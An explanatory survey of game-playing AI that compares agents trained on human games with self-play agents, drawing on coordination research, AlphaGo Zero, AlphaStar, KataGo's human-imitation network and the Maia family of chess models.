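# Human-like and superhuman play in game AI: are agents trained on human data easier for people to work with than agents trained by self-play?

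## Two ways to train a game-playing agent, and what "easier to work with" means

The strongest modern game-playing programs learn to play instead of following rules written by a programmer. Some learn by imitating recorded games between people. Others play with or against copies of themselves, often for millions of games, and training reinforces the choices that led to good results. Many programs combine the two methods.

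Researchers long compared such programs mainly by strength. How easy they are to work with also matters once people play with them as teammates, opponents or pupils, or share a road with a program that learned to drive in a simulator. Training on human games can be expected to make a program's play more recognizable to people, but recognizable play does not necessarily make a program easier to work with. Many people are poor partners, and a program that played exactly like one of them could be too. A program could also be easy to work with even if no person plays the way it does.

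### Learning from reward and learning from records

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error, without showing it examples of good moves. The agent receives a description of the current situation, picks an action, and from time to time gets a number called the reward, such as one point for a win or twenty for each dish a kitchen team delivers. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. After each batch of games, the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

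In self-play, an agent learns a two-player game with a copy of itself as the other player. The copy improves as the agent improves, so the other player is always at the agent's level. The developers don't need records of human games.

Behavioral cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, uses no reward. Developers split recorded games into pairs of a situation and the action a person took in it, then train a model to predict the action from the situation, much as they would train one to label photographs. The model outputs a probability for each available action. If 70 of every 100 players in some situation went right and 30 went left, a perfect clone gives "right" a probability of 0.7. If developers have it sample from these probabilities, it goes right 70% of the time. If they have it take the most probable action, it always goes right, and so behaves more uniformly than the people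 it copies.

A well-known weakness of cloning is that the recordings cover only the situations that people reached. One odd action can take the clone into a situation that no recording covers, where its predictions are poor and its next action is likely to be odd too. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use distributional shift. A self-play agent also encounters distributional shift when it first plays with a person.

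### The range between the extremes

J(A, B) denotes the average score when agent A plays with partner B in a game where both receive the same reward. Plain self-play searches for a policy A that scores well with a copy of itself, which means a high J(A, A). At the other extreme, pure imitation trains an agent only to predict people's actions, without using J.

Training a best response to a human model falls between these two methods. A human model is a program, usually a behavioral clone, that stands in for a person while another agent trains. Developers freeze the model H and use reinforcement learning to find the agent A that maximizes J(A, H). They use human data only to build H. Training doesn't reward the agent for resembling a person, so it may play quite differently from one, as long as its play works well with what people do.

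In human-regularized training, the agent seeks reward, by reinforcement learning or by searching ahead, but is penalized for straying from what a clone predicts people would do. The heavier the penalty, the more the agent plays like the clone and the less it pursues reward. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe a version with two such weights. One sets how closely the agent assumes other players follow human habits, and the other sets how closely it follows them itself. If both are high, the agent imitates human play. If only the first is high, it approaches a best response to a human model. If both are low, it approaches an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone, which is also the goal of self-play.

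An agent "trained on human data" may copy human choices, train with a partner modeled on humans, or be penalized for departing from human play. A finding about one of these designs is weak evidence about the other two. Developers can also train an agent to imitate humans and then continue with ordinary self-play, but nothing in that second stage keeps its play close to human play.

The remaining design uses no human data and trains the agent with a partner population, a set of varied agents, instead of a single copy of itself. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) do this in two stages. They first train 32 self-play agents that differ only in their random starting point, and save each one at the beginning, middle and end of its training. The different starting points lead to different habits, and the early versions stand in for unskilled players.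 They then freeze all the saved agents and train a new agent to score well across the whole pool. Because the partners cannot change, the new agent has to adapt to them. Among later papers, *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) uses 16 partners and adds an explicit incentive for them to differ in style, while Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, generate partners from a continuous range of behaviors instead of a fixed list.

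Researchers train an agent with a population of partners on the assumption that variety among the partners matters more than how human-like they are. If the agent can work with enough different unfamiliar partners, it should be able to work with people too.

### Why a partner's mistake helps in one game and hurts in another

Self-play produced superhuman programs in chess, Go and poker without human data. These programs faced people only after training, and still played well against them. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why with two small game trees. In both, the agent first chooses left or right, then the person chooses left or right. The two choices together determine the payoff.

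In the competitive tree, the agent tries to get a high payoff and the person tries to keep it low. If the agent goes right, the person can go left, which gives the agent 3, or right, which gives it 7. The agent's left branch is worth less than 3 against a competent opponent, so the agent goes right and calculates a payoff of 3. If the person then goes right by mistake, the agent gets 7. No mistake by the person in that branch can hurt the agent, because 3 is the least it can receive there.

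In the cooperative tree, both players receive the same payoff. They get the best outcome, 8, if the agent goes left and the person then goes right. The agent goes left, with a predicted payoff of 8, but the person goes left by mistake and both receive 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

Both times, the agent assumed that the other player would play perfectly, which is cautious with an opponent but optimistic with a partner. Suppose the person errs with probability p. Going left is then worth 8 − 7p on average. If the other branch guaranteed 5, it would be better whenever p exceeded 3/7, or about 43%. An agent trained only with its own skilled copy can't estimate p for people, but one trained with a reasonable clone of human play can.

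The competitive half of the argument applies to two-player zero-sum games in general, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In these games, sound self-play methods converge to a minimax equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues note that in a balanced game, a player at that equilibrium will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee holds only for a fully converged policy, which training can only approach in a large game. It also guarantees only a minimum result, and an agent that knew its opponent's particular weaknesses might win by more.

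Shared-reward games have no such guaranteed minimum, even with more computing power. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest example. If two copies of an agent can send each other free-form messages, they will develop a code that works, but it will almost certainly not be English.

### Conventions, and two good agents that fail together

Unlike the payoff tree, where the person made a mistake, the language example involves no mistake by either the English speaker or the agents. The speaker cannot follow the agents' private code because they lack a common convention, an arbitrary but shared way of doing things. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, treat a convention as one of several possible equilibria in a coordination game. For example, cars that learn in simulation may avoid one another perfectly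 but drive on the wrong side of the road for the country where they are deployed. To address this, Lerer and Peysakhovich combine self-play with a small set of recorded actions from the group the agent will join, which steers learning toward that group's equilibrium. This is an early form of human-regularized training.

A simple example is two players who meet head-on in a corridor. They pass if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left, and they collide if one keeps right and the other keeps left. Self-play easily finds one of the two solutions, but which one it finds is a matter of chance. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that two robots trained separately would therefore crash half the time when paired, although each passes its own copy without crashing.

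Suppose, for illustration, that the agent now meets people in the corridor, 70% of whom keep right and 30% of whom keep left. The agent and the person must choose at the same moment. The designs then perform as follows.

| Design | Where the human data goes | Chance of passing a random person |
|---|---|---|
| Pure imitator, drawing from its probabilities | The agent's own choices | 58% |
| Best response to a human model | The training partner | 70% |
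| Human-regularized training | A penalty on the agent's choices | 58% to 70%, depending on the penalty |
| Self-play with a partner population | Not used | 50% on average |
| Plain self-play | Not used | 70% or 30%, depending on the training run |

The imitator's figure is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, because it reproduces people's disagreement with one another as well as their habits. The best response keeps right every time. Under human-regularized training, both sides of the corridor earn the same reward, so the penalty makes the agent choose the right side.

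The order changes if the agent has time to watch the person's first step. An agent trained with partners, half of whom keep left and half of whom keep right, will have learned to watch because no fixed habit works with all of them, so it can pass nearly everyone. A plain self-play agent did not need to watch during training, because its copy always took the same side.

Zero-shot coordination is the general problem of playing well with a partner one has never played with before. The name comes from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), which illustrates the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so two separately trained agents match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would do far better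 with the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out, but an algorithm that maximizes an agent's score with its own copy will never choose it. Other-Play, the paper's training method, finds that lever by pairing the agent with copies for which the interchangeable parts of the game, such as the nine 1-point levers, have been shuffled.

Hu and colleagues used "zero-shot coordination" in a strict sense, where both partners' designers prepared them to play with strangers and neither partner has any data on how the other behaves. Human partners fit this definition only loosely because they bring habits from outside the game. Faced with ten real levers, for example, many might just pull the first. Success at zero-shot coordination between programs is therefore at best indirect evidence about human partners, although later authors, including Strouse and colleagues, also use the term for play with people.

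Developers usually test how well programs work together through cross-play, which pairs separately trained agents. In the resulting grid of scores, entry (i, j) is J(Aᵢ, Aⱼ), and the diagonal holds each agent's score with its own copy. Much lower scores off the diagonal suggest that the agents' conventions do not match. A second test uses a human proxy, a model of human play that developers keep out of training and use in place of real people. Carroll and colleagues split their recorded games in two, using one half to build the training partner and the other to build the proxy. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) follows a sequence that has become common, testing agents in cross-play, then with a cloned proxy, and then with recruited people who play with them and fill in a questionnaire.

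### Measuring human-likeness

Human-likeness is how closely an agent's behavior resembles people's, and researchers measure it in three ways that need not agree.

Move-matching accuracy is the share of positions in which a model's top choice is the move the person actually played. It is exact and easy to compute, but hard to interpret without knowing the highest achievable score. If 60% of players choose one move in a position and 40% choose another, no model can match more than 60% of them. Rautureau and Piette (2025), in *CogniPlay*, point out that perfect matching is therefore an unrealistic target, and propose estimating the highest achievable score from how consistent the human records are with one another. They add that a model may predict recorded moves well but still generalize poorly, which would cast doubt on how human-like it is.

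Behavioral statistics compare overall patterns of play, such as reaction times, routes through a map, aiming precision and idle time. An agent can resemble people on these measures without matching any individual human move. An agent that matches most human moves can still be recognizably non-human because it never hesitates.

Observers' judgments come from people who watch or play a game and then judge how human-like a player seemed. In a game version of the Turing test, they decide whether a player is human. In a ranking test, such as the one in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025), they watch two videos side by side and pick the more human-like player, though both may be trained agents. Such tests need a game that allows enough variety in how people play. Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025) remark in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like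 Agents in Virtual Game Environments* that nobody can tell a person from a program at tic-tac-toe. They also point out that people differ, which complicates all three measures. A beginner and a professional play very differently, so calling an agent human-like means little without specifying which people it plays like.

### Measuring ease

"Easier to work with" divides further, into at least four things.

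The joint score with a stranger is the score a person and an agent achieve together without practice. Researchers report this measure most readily, but it can mislead, because a very capable agent may earn a good score by doing nearly everything itself. When the agent is an opponent or a teacher, there is no joint score, so the comparison has to rely on the other measures.

Stated preference is which partner people say they would rather have. After every two rounds, Strouse and colleagues used a five-point scale to ask participants which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly.

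An agent is predictable if the person can tell what it will do next. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) had participants rate predictability separately from preference and trust. Human-likeness should make an agent more predictable, since people have long practice at anticipating other people, but an agent that always takes the same route is predictable too.

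The last consideration is how much the person must adapt. People learn during a game, so if an agent always takes the same path, its partner soon learns when to step aside, and the joint score recovers even though only the person has adapted. A cloned proxy cannot learn this way, so tests with proxies may make an inflexible agent look worse than it would with real people. But scores with real people may hide how much they had to adapt. Few studies measure this adaptation directly. Researchers can look for it in collisions, in who gives way, and in how differently people play with the agent than with one another.

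## Go and StarCraft II: what human data leaves in the play

Go and StarCraft II show what happens to human habits when a program that learned from people's games goes on to train by self-play, and how much of human play a program can find without learning from human games. Both games are contests between two sides, so they can't show whether a program makes a good teammate. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built the best-known programs for both.

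### AlphaGo with and without human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and the player who encloses more of the board wins. In the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, one neural network learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through reinforcement learning. Another network estimated which side would win. A search procedure used both, looking ahead mainly along moves that the first network rated as likely. In March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

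AlphaGo was trained on human games but still played some moves that people would rarely choose. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) describes its move 37 against Lee, which seemed to violate long-standing Go tradition. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a person playing that move at 1 in 10,000. This estimate came from human data, but the program's search could still select moves that the estimate rated as unlikely.

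Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, then removed the human games altogether. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, starts with random moves and learns from self-play alone. A single network takes in the position and puts out a probability p for every move and a number v between −1 and 1 that forecasts the result. Before each move of a self-play game, a search runs 1,600 simulations guided by p and v. It returns a revised set of probabilities π, which usually favor much stronger moves. When the game ends with result z (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), training adjusts the network to make this sum smaller, along with a minor term that discourages large weights:

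(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The squared term pulls the forecast toward the actual result. The other term pulls the network's immediate choices toward those the search made by looking ahead. In effect, the network is trained by behavioral cloning of its own search. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to copy.

To find out what human data would have added, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict moves in amateur games from KGS, an online Go server. They then tested the networks, without search, on professional games that none had trained on.

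| Network | Professional moves matched | Error in forecasting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-play network did, even though it had learned from amateurs. But it was a much weaker player, and the self-play network, combined with search, beat it within the first 24 hours of training. The self-play networks also predicted the winners of professional games more accurately, according to the errors in the table, although a sentence in the paper's main text gives the reverse order.

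After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days on 29 million self-play games, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 to 11. Master is the closest test of a human start followed by self-play, because it used the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but began by imitating human games. It had already beaten top professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human games didn't prevent superhuman play. The human start may have held Master back a little against AlphaGo Zero, but Master also kept some handcrafted inputs from earlier versions, and the match result isn't enough to separate the two effects.

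Silver and colleagues take the gap in move prediction as a sign that AlphaGo Zero may play in a qualitatively different way from people. But the gap is only about five percentage points, and a program that never saw a human game still chose the professional's move about half the time. In many Go positions one move is clearly best, and both a professional and a strong program will find it. The larger self-play network also matched professionals more often than the smaller one did, which is hard to explain if getting stronger simply made the program play less like people. Move-matching accuracy at this level therefore partly reflects the skill that programs and professionals have in common, as well as any habits they share.

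### Openings that self-play found again, and ones it replaced

The difference between self-play and human tradition is clearer in the corners. Go players learn joseki, standard sequences of corner moves that professionals regard as fair to both sides. Silver and colleagues tracked how often AlphaGo Zero played five common joseki that it discovered during training. They also found that its most frequent corner sequence changed over time. After 10 hours, that sequence contained a weak move. After 47 hours, it was a form of the 3-3 invasion that professionals also use, in which a player enters a corner where the opponent already has a stone. AlphaGo Zero later switched to a new variation of that invasion, and by the end of training it preferred several corner variations that had been unknown to professionals.

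AlphaGo Zero learned Go in partly the same order as people do. Three hours into training, it concentrated on capturing stones, like a human beginner. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of territory, influence and keeping groups of stones alive. But it learned ladders, zigzag capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only much later, although they are among the first things people learn.

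A joseki, a standard corner sequence in Go, is good or bad regardless of who else plays it, unlike an arbitrary convention such as keeping right in a corridor. Self-play therefore tends to keep strong human openings and discard those that people were merely used to. The joseki that self-play rediscovered suggest that humans were less mistaken than the top-ranked player Ke Jie said after losing to AlphaGo Master in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) quotes him as saying that computers had shown humans to be "completely wrong" about Go.

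### AlphaStar's three uses of human replays

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which each player gathers resources, constructs buildings, trains an army and scouts an opponent whose base is mostly hidden. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, with roughly 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. Each player commands one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and call for different strategies.

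*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, which uses human games at every stage of training. The developers trained its starting policy, a behavioral clone, on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then refined it on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. Without further training, this clone rated above 84% of ranked human players on the game's public server.

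Reinforcement learning then improves the clone, but penalizes the agent when its action probabilities depart from the original clone's. The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. This makes AlphaStar an example of human-regularized training.

Human build orders also influence the agent's play. From each recorded game, the developers extracted the first 20 units and buildings the player made, in order, and a list of everything that appeared during the game. In part of its training, the agent receives this summary from a randomly chosen human game and earns extra reward for following it. One reward depends on how many insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn the agent's build order into the person's. Another depends on how many differences there are between the list from the agent's game and the list from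 the person's. Each reward is active only a quarter of the time. The agent therefore keeps practicing strategies that some people play, even when they are not currently its best way to win.

AlphaStar trained against a league of almost 900 past and present agents, some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the others. After 44 days, it was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players with all three races. That put it in Grandmaster, the top tier, though an outside expert quoted by Garisto (2019) said it was "not yet even close" to world-champion level.

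Vinyals and colleagues tested what each use of human data contributed by comparing reduced versions of their agent, which played only Protoss against Protoss on one map and had far less training. They rated these versions by Elo, where a larger gap between two players means a more lopsided match. On their scale, a program that never acts scores 0, and the game's built-in "Very Easy" and "Elite" opponents score 418 and 603.

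| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from the clone | 1400 |
| The same, with human build orders as well | 1540 |

Removing the build orders lowers the agent's rating by 140 points, and removing the penalty as well lowers it by another 380. The agent then still starts from human play, but nothing keeps it close to human play during reinforcement learning, and it rates only 84 points above the clone that had no reinforcement learning. Without human data, the agent rates below the "Very Easy" opponent. The penalty accounts for most of what reinforcement learning gained in this setting, probably because an agent without it soon settles on a few tactics that beat its current opponents and loses the variety it had copied from people.

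These ratings measure strength, and there is much less evidence on how human-like AlphaStar seemed. Its interface let it select groups of units more flexibly than a person can, and aim more precisely at places outside the camera's view. It seemed to make little use of either ability, which Vinyals and colleagues attributed to its human training data. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player who worked on the project, wrote that AlphaStar's control "doesn't feel superhuman", but he credited much of this to limits the developers had imposed, such as a restricted camera view. AlphaStar was also limited to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. Such limits might make an agent trained purely by self-play feel more human too, and no comparison separated their effect from that of the human data.

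### Why Go needs no human examples to get started

A Go program can learn from its first games even if it plays at random. AlphaGo Zero's training games stop after at most 722 moves and are then scored, so every game has a winner. In StarCraft II, a player loses only when they have no buildings left. Two programs acting at random would seldom get that far, so most of their games would teach them nothing about winning.

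Search gives Go another advantage. AlphaGo Zero has the exact rules of the game and can simulate what follows from any move. Its search therefore finds better moves than its network would alone, and the network learns from them at every turn. AlphaStar has no exact model of StarCraft II, and much of the opponent's position is hidden. It doesn't use search and has to learn from the results of long games which of its thousands of actions mattered.

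Vinyals and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. Flying units might serve it better, but only if it makes the right buildings, trains the units and controls them skillfully. An agent that does any part of this badly will lose more often, so training steers it back to ground units. Random variation is very unlikely to produce the whole sequence, which runs to thousands of steps, but human replays already contain it.

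Strategies in StarCraft II can beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that always trains against its latest copy may go around that cycle indefinitely without improving. AlphaStar's researchers counted about 3 million three-way cycles in its league that involved at least one agent trained to find weaknesses in others, but only around 200 among the main agents alone. Silver and colleagues saw no such cycling in AlphaGo Zero's training.

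These results don't prove that learning StarCraft II from scratch is impossible. The run without human data was short, and designers can guide exploration in other ways, such as the handcrafted rewards used to train OpenAI Five, which plays the team game Dota 2. Human data mainly helped AlphaStar find strategies worth practicing, and any resemblance to human play was a by-product.

### What professionals learned from the programs

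Superhuman Go programs also influenced human play once they became available. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues analyzed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. They scored each move with KataGo, a freely available superhuman program that learned by self-play. They compared KataGo's estimated chance of winning after its own best move with its estimate after the professional's move. A move that is 3 percentage points worse than KataGo's scores 97 out of 100.

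They also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence found in no previous game in the data. The earlier this move came, the more novel the game.

The quality of professional Go players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of superhuman programs in 2017. Players also began making novel moves earlier in their games. Before these changes, a novel move was on average 0.61 points worse than a familiar one. Familiar moves then improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, leaving novel moves only 0.09 points worse.

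Shin and colleagues tested whether players had only memorized sequences the programs often play. They removed every human move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, and found a similar improvement in the rest. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, and by that stage 99% of games have reached a sequence never played before. Players even improved in their replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations, where a memorized line would be no use.

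A before-and-after comparison can't establish that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* summarizes a natural experiment that makes a causal link more plausible. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to such programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Using KataGo as the judge remains a weakness, because it was itself trained by self-play and a professional who merely copies its choices in close positions will score higher. This probably inflates the gain but doesn't account for all of it, because KataGo is so much stronger than any person.

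The change also affects how to measure human-likeness. Brinkmann and colleagues note that professionals' moves have increasingly matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, with a steep rise since 2017. If professionals copy a self-play program, the program will score as more human-like on move-matching accuracy even if it hasn't changed. This score depends on when people played the games as well as on how skilled they were.

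Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found a smaller effect in 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024. Beheim measured how much the distribution of the first two moves changed from one period to the next. The rate of change spiked in 2018 but soon fell back to its level before AlphaGo, and no major new family of openings appeared. Openings changed far more in the 1930s, when young Japanese professionals tried radically new ones. Beheim's result is compatible with that of Shin and colleagues, because eight combinations of the first two moves cover 90% of the games, and most of what professionals could learn from the programs came later in the game, which this measure does not cover.

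### KataGo's imitation of a chosen rank

In July 2024 KataGo's developers released an additional network, trained on human games, that predicts people's moves. It learned from players of many ranks and periods, and the user chooses which of them it should imitate. Amateur Go ranks run from about 30 kyu, for beginners, down to 1 kyu and then up from 1 dan to 9 dan. In the examples in KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, the network predicts that a 20 kyu player will follow the opponent's last move, a 1 dan player will make good local shape, and a 9 dan player will place a stone directly on the opponent's weak point. It can also imitate professionals of a given year as far back as 1800. A developer noted in *KataGo v1.15.x*, a discussion on the Online Go Server's forum, that its predictions for the 3-3 invasion change sharply between 2017 and 2018. The human games it learned from already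 contain what people had learned from self-play programs.

Used alone, the network chooses a move without looking ahead, which the developers compare to a strong player's first instinct. They warn that its predictions are less accurate at high dan ranks, where players calculate more. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) measured how much lookahead helps by training pairs of models to correct the network's predictions, one with the results of a KataGo search and one without. The search made almost no difference for amateurs of 5 dan and above. For professionals, it reduced prediction error by 1.8% in games from 2014–15 and by 2.2% in games from 2025. Since the earlier games were played before AlphaGo beat Lee, the gain can't come only from professionals memorizing computer moves. Imitating a professional well therefore seems to require some lookahead as well as records of human games.

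Players can use the network as an opponent of roughly their own strength, or combine it with KataGo's usual search to get strong play in a more human style. AI Sensei, a commercial Go service, offers human-like opponents from 30 kyu to 9 dan, but does not name the network behind them. The network might also estimate a player's rank from a game record. The developer first suggested multiplying together, for each rank, the probabilities the network gives to the moves actually played, and then comparing the products. If players of one rank would choose each move with probability 0.3 and players of another with probability 0.2, then after 20 moves the first rank is over 3,000 times as likely, assuming both were equally likely at the start. The developer did not know how well this would work.

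Some players on the forum worried that human-like programs would make cheating harder to detect. The developer replied that programs imitating human play at a fairly strong amateur level had existed since about 2013, and that cheating detection in chess already relies on other evidence, such as how players use their time.

Reviewing games may be the most promising use of a network trained on human play. A superhuman program often recommends moves whose point a weak player can't see. KataGo's *Extra Networks* suggests using the human network as a filter, on the grounds that of two equally bad mistakes, the one most players of the same rank would have avoided is more worth studying. A forum member similarly argued that superhuman variations may only confuse a 12-kyu player, who would learn more from good moves that a 5-kyu player could have found. Shin and colleagues found that professionals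 improved after the arrival of programs that hadn't learned to explain themselves or to play like people, so experts evidently don't need a human-like teacher. Weaker players could plausibly benefit from one, but so far the support for this is opinions like these, not a comparison of how much they learn.

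## Chess: predicting human moves and playing alongside people

By about 2005, chess engines, the programs that calculate chess moves, could beat any person, so most people who play against a computer want a weaker opponent, preferably one that makes the kinds of mistakes a person would. Chess suits research on human play because millions of rated games are on record. Most of the studies below use games from Lichess, a free website where people had played over a billion games by 2020. Lichess ratings resemble Elo ratings. The average is about 1500, one player in ten is above 2000, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 75% of the available points.

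### Why a weakened engine doesn't play like a person

The usual way to weaken an engine is to limit how far ahead it can search. Lichess offers eight such versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, as opponents. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether versions like these choose the moves people make. They collected games between players of similar strength, 10,000 for each of nine rating bands from 1100 to 1900. They left out the first few moves, which many players know by heart, and moves by players with less than 30 seconds left. Then they measured each version's move-matching accuracy, which is how often it chose the move the human played.

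The limited versions of Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Every version matched strong players better than weak ones, and the versions with the deepest search were the best predictors at almost every rating. The strongest version would therefore be the best choice for predicting a weak player's moves, even though it plays far better than that player.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also tested Leela, an open-source program that learned chess by self-play and was modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned the same way. A developer can weaken Leela by using a copy saved early in its training. The strongest copy matched up to 46% of human moves, more than any version of Stockfish, even though it had learned from no human games. But the weaker copies did not resemble weaker people. One copy of intermediate strength matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated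 1100, 1500 or 1900.

Limiting how far ahead a chess engine searches changes how often it errs, but doesn't make its errors human. An engine that searches three moves ahead will never miss a trick that takes two, but it can't detect a threat just beyond its limit. A person may follow a familiar attack for six moves and then leave a piece where the opponent can take it. The engine and the person can still have the same rating, because a rating measures only results and not the reasons for them.

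### Maia: a separate model for each rating band

Maia, which McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built, uses AlphaZero's type of neural network but is trained by behavioral cloning instead of self-play. It consists of nine networks, each trained on 12 million human games from a single rating band. Each network receives the current position and each side's last six moves, and predicts the next move without searching ahead. Adding a search lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, while including the recent moves raised it by about 3.

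Each network was most accurate for players at or slightly above the level it was trained on, with peaks between 50.8% and 52.9%. The worst mismatch, the 1900 network predicting the moves of 1100-rated players, still reached 46%, which equaled Leela's best result. Maia also predicted people's blunders better than Leela did. Predicting blunders requires having learned how people go wrong, whereas a model could predict ordinary moves fairly well just by choosing good moves.

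Of the nine networks, the 1100 and 1900 versions chose the same move in 65% of positions, so a weak club player and a fairly strong one differ in a minority of moves.

### One model for every rating

Because the nine networks learned separately, their predictions are not always consistent across skill levels. Maia may predict that players at one level will handle a position correctly, that slightly stronger players will blunder, and that even stronger players will handle it correctly. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) replaced the nine networks with a single one, *Maia-2*, which takes both players' ratings as input, much as KataGo's human-imitation network takes a Go rank. They trained it on 169 million games of rapid chess, in which each player has roughly 8 to 15 minutes.

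Maia-2's predictions change more smoothly with rating than the original Maia's. The probability it gave to the best move rose steadily with rating in 27% of test positions, compared with only 1% for the original. A smooth progression would be useful in teaching, for showing learners what a slightly better player would do. Changing the rating of the player to move altered Maia-2's prediction in up to 22% of positions, and changing the opponent's rating altered it in up to 6%.

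Maia-2 predicted human moves slightly more accurately than the original Maia, which was designed to use different networks for players of different ratings. Averaged over three groups of players, Maia-2 matched 53.25% of moves. Using the best of the original's 1100, 1500 and 1900 networks for each group gives an average of about 52.4%, so Maia-2's lead is 0.8 points. The best single Maia network averaged 51.39% across the three groups. In a randomized trial on Lichess, players were almost as likely to ask the original for a rematch (40.3%) as Maia-2 (41.2%).

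Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) introduced Allie in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. Allie processes a game the way a language model processes text, with moves in place of words. They started from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it on 91 million games of blitz, in which each player usually has 3 to 5 minutes. Allie receives every move since the start of the game. It predicts a person's next move, how long they would think and whether they would resign. Its predicted thinking times correlated with the real ones at 0.70. It resigned in 86% of the positions where people had resigned, and in only 0.1% of those where they had played on.

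*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, which returns to using the board position as input. Its network processes each of the 64 squares as a separate item and learns how squares relate through the way pieces move. For example, two opposite corners are far apart on the board but only one bishop move from each other. Maia-3 was trained on Lichess blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025, sampled to give all skill levels equal weight. Its input also includes the seven previous positions, because people follow plans that their earlier moves reveal, even though in theory a player needs little beyond the current position. In a small version of Maia-3, adding this history raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, mainly for weaker players.

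Monroe and colleagues compared all four programs on the test set that Zhang and colleagues had assembled, 884,049 positions from blitz games.

| Model | Games it learned from | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network nearest the player's rating | 12 million per rating band | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 169 million rapid games | 52.0% |
| Allie, without search | 91 million blitz games | 55.7% |
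| Allie, with search | The same | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | Blitz games, 2023 to mid-2025 | 57.1% |

Maia-2 may have scored low partly because it was trained on slower games. GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, matched 53.7% of moves, more than either earlier Maia model, though its training text may have included a great many games.

Further gains are likely to be small for most players. Monroe and colleagues found that accuracy levels off at around 50% for players of low and intermediate skill, whose choices are too inconsistent for any model to predict much better. Maia-3 improved most on earlier models without search, by up to 5 points, when predicting very strong players, whose moves are more consistent but take more chess understanding to work out. As in Go, a model's accuracy therefore depends partly on its skill at the game.

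Monroe and colleagues used the same network design to improve playing strength rather than to predict human moves. They trained it on Leela's self-play games, which made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger and helped it win several tournaments ahead of Stockfish. Whether a network of this kind plays like a club player or a superhuman engine depends on the games it learns from.

### Adding the clock

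People play worse when they are short of time, but Maia-3 receives no information about the clock. Its developers also left out of the training data the rest of any game once a player had under 30 seconds left. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) kept Maia-3's design and added four inputs. One describes the game's time limits, two give the time each player has left, and the last summarizes how quickly the players made the previous eight moves.

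A 79-million-parameter version, the same size as Maia-3, matched the human's move in 56.8% of 1.49 million positions from games played in May 2026, 1.34 percentage points more than Maia-3. The lead was 4.92 points when players had less than 5% of their starting time left, which is under nine seconds in a three-minute game.

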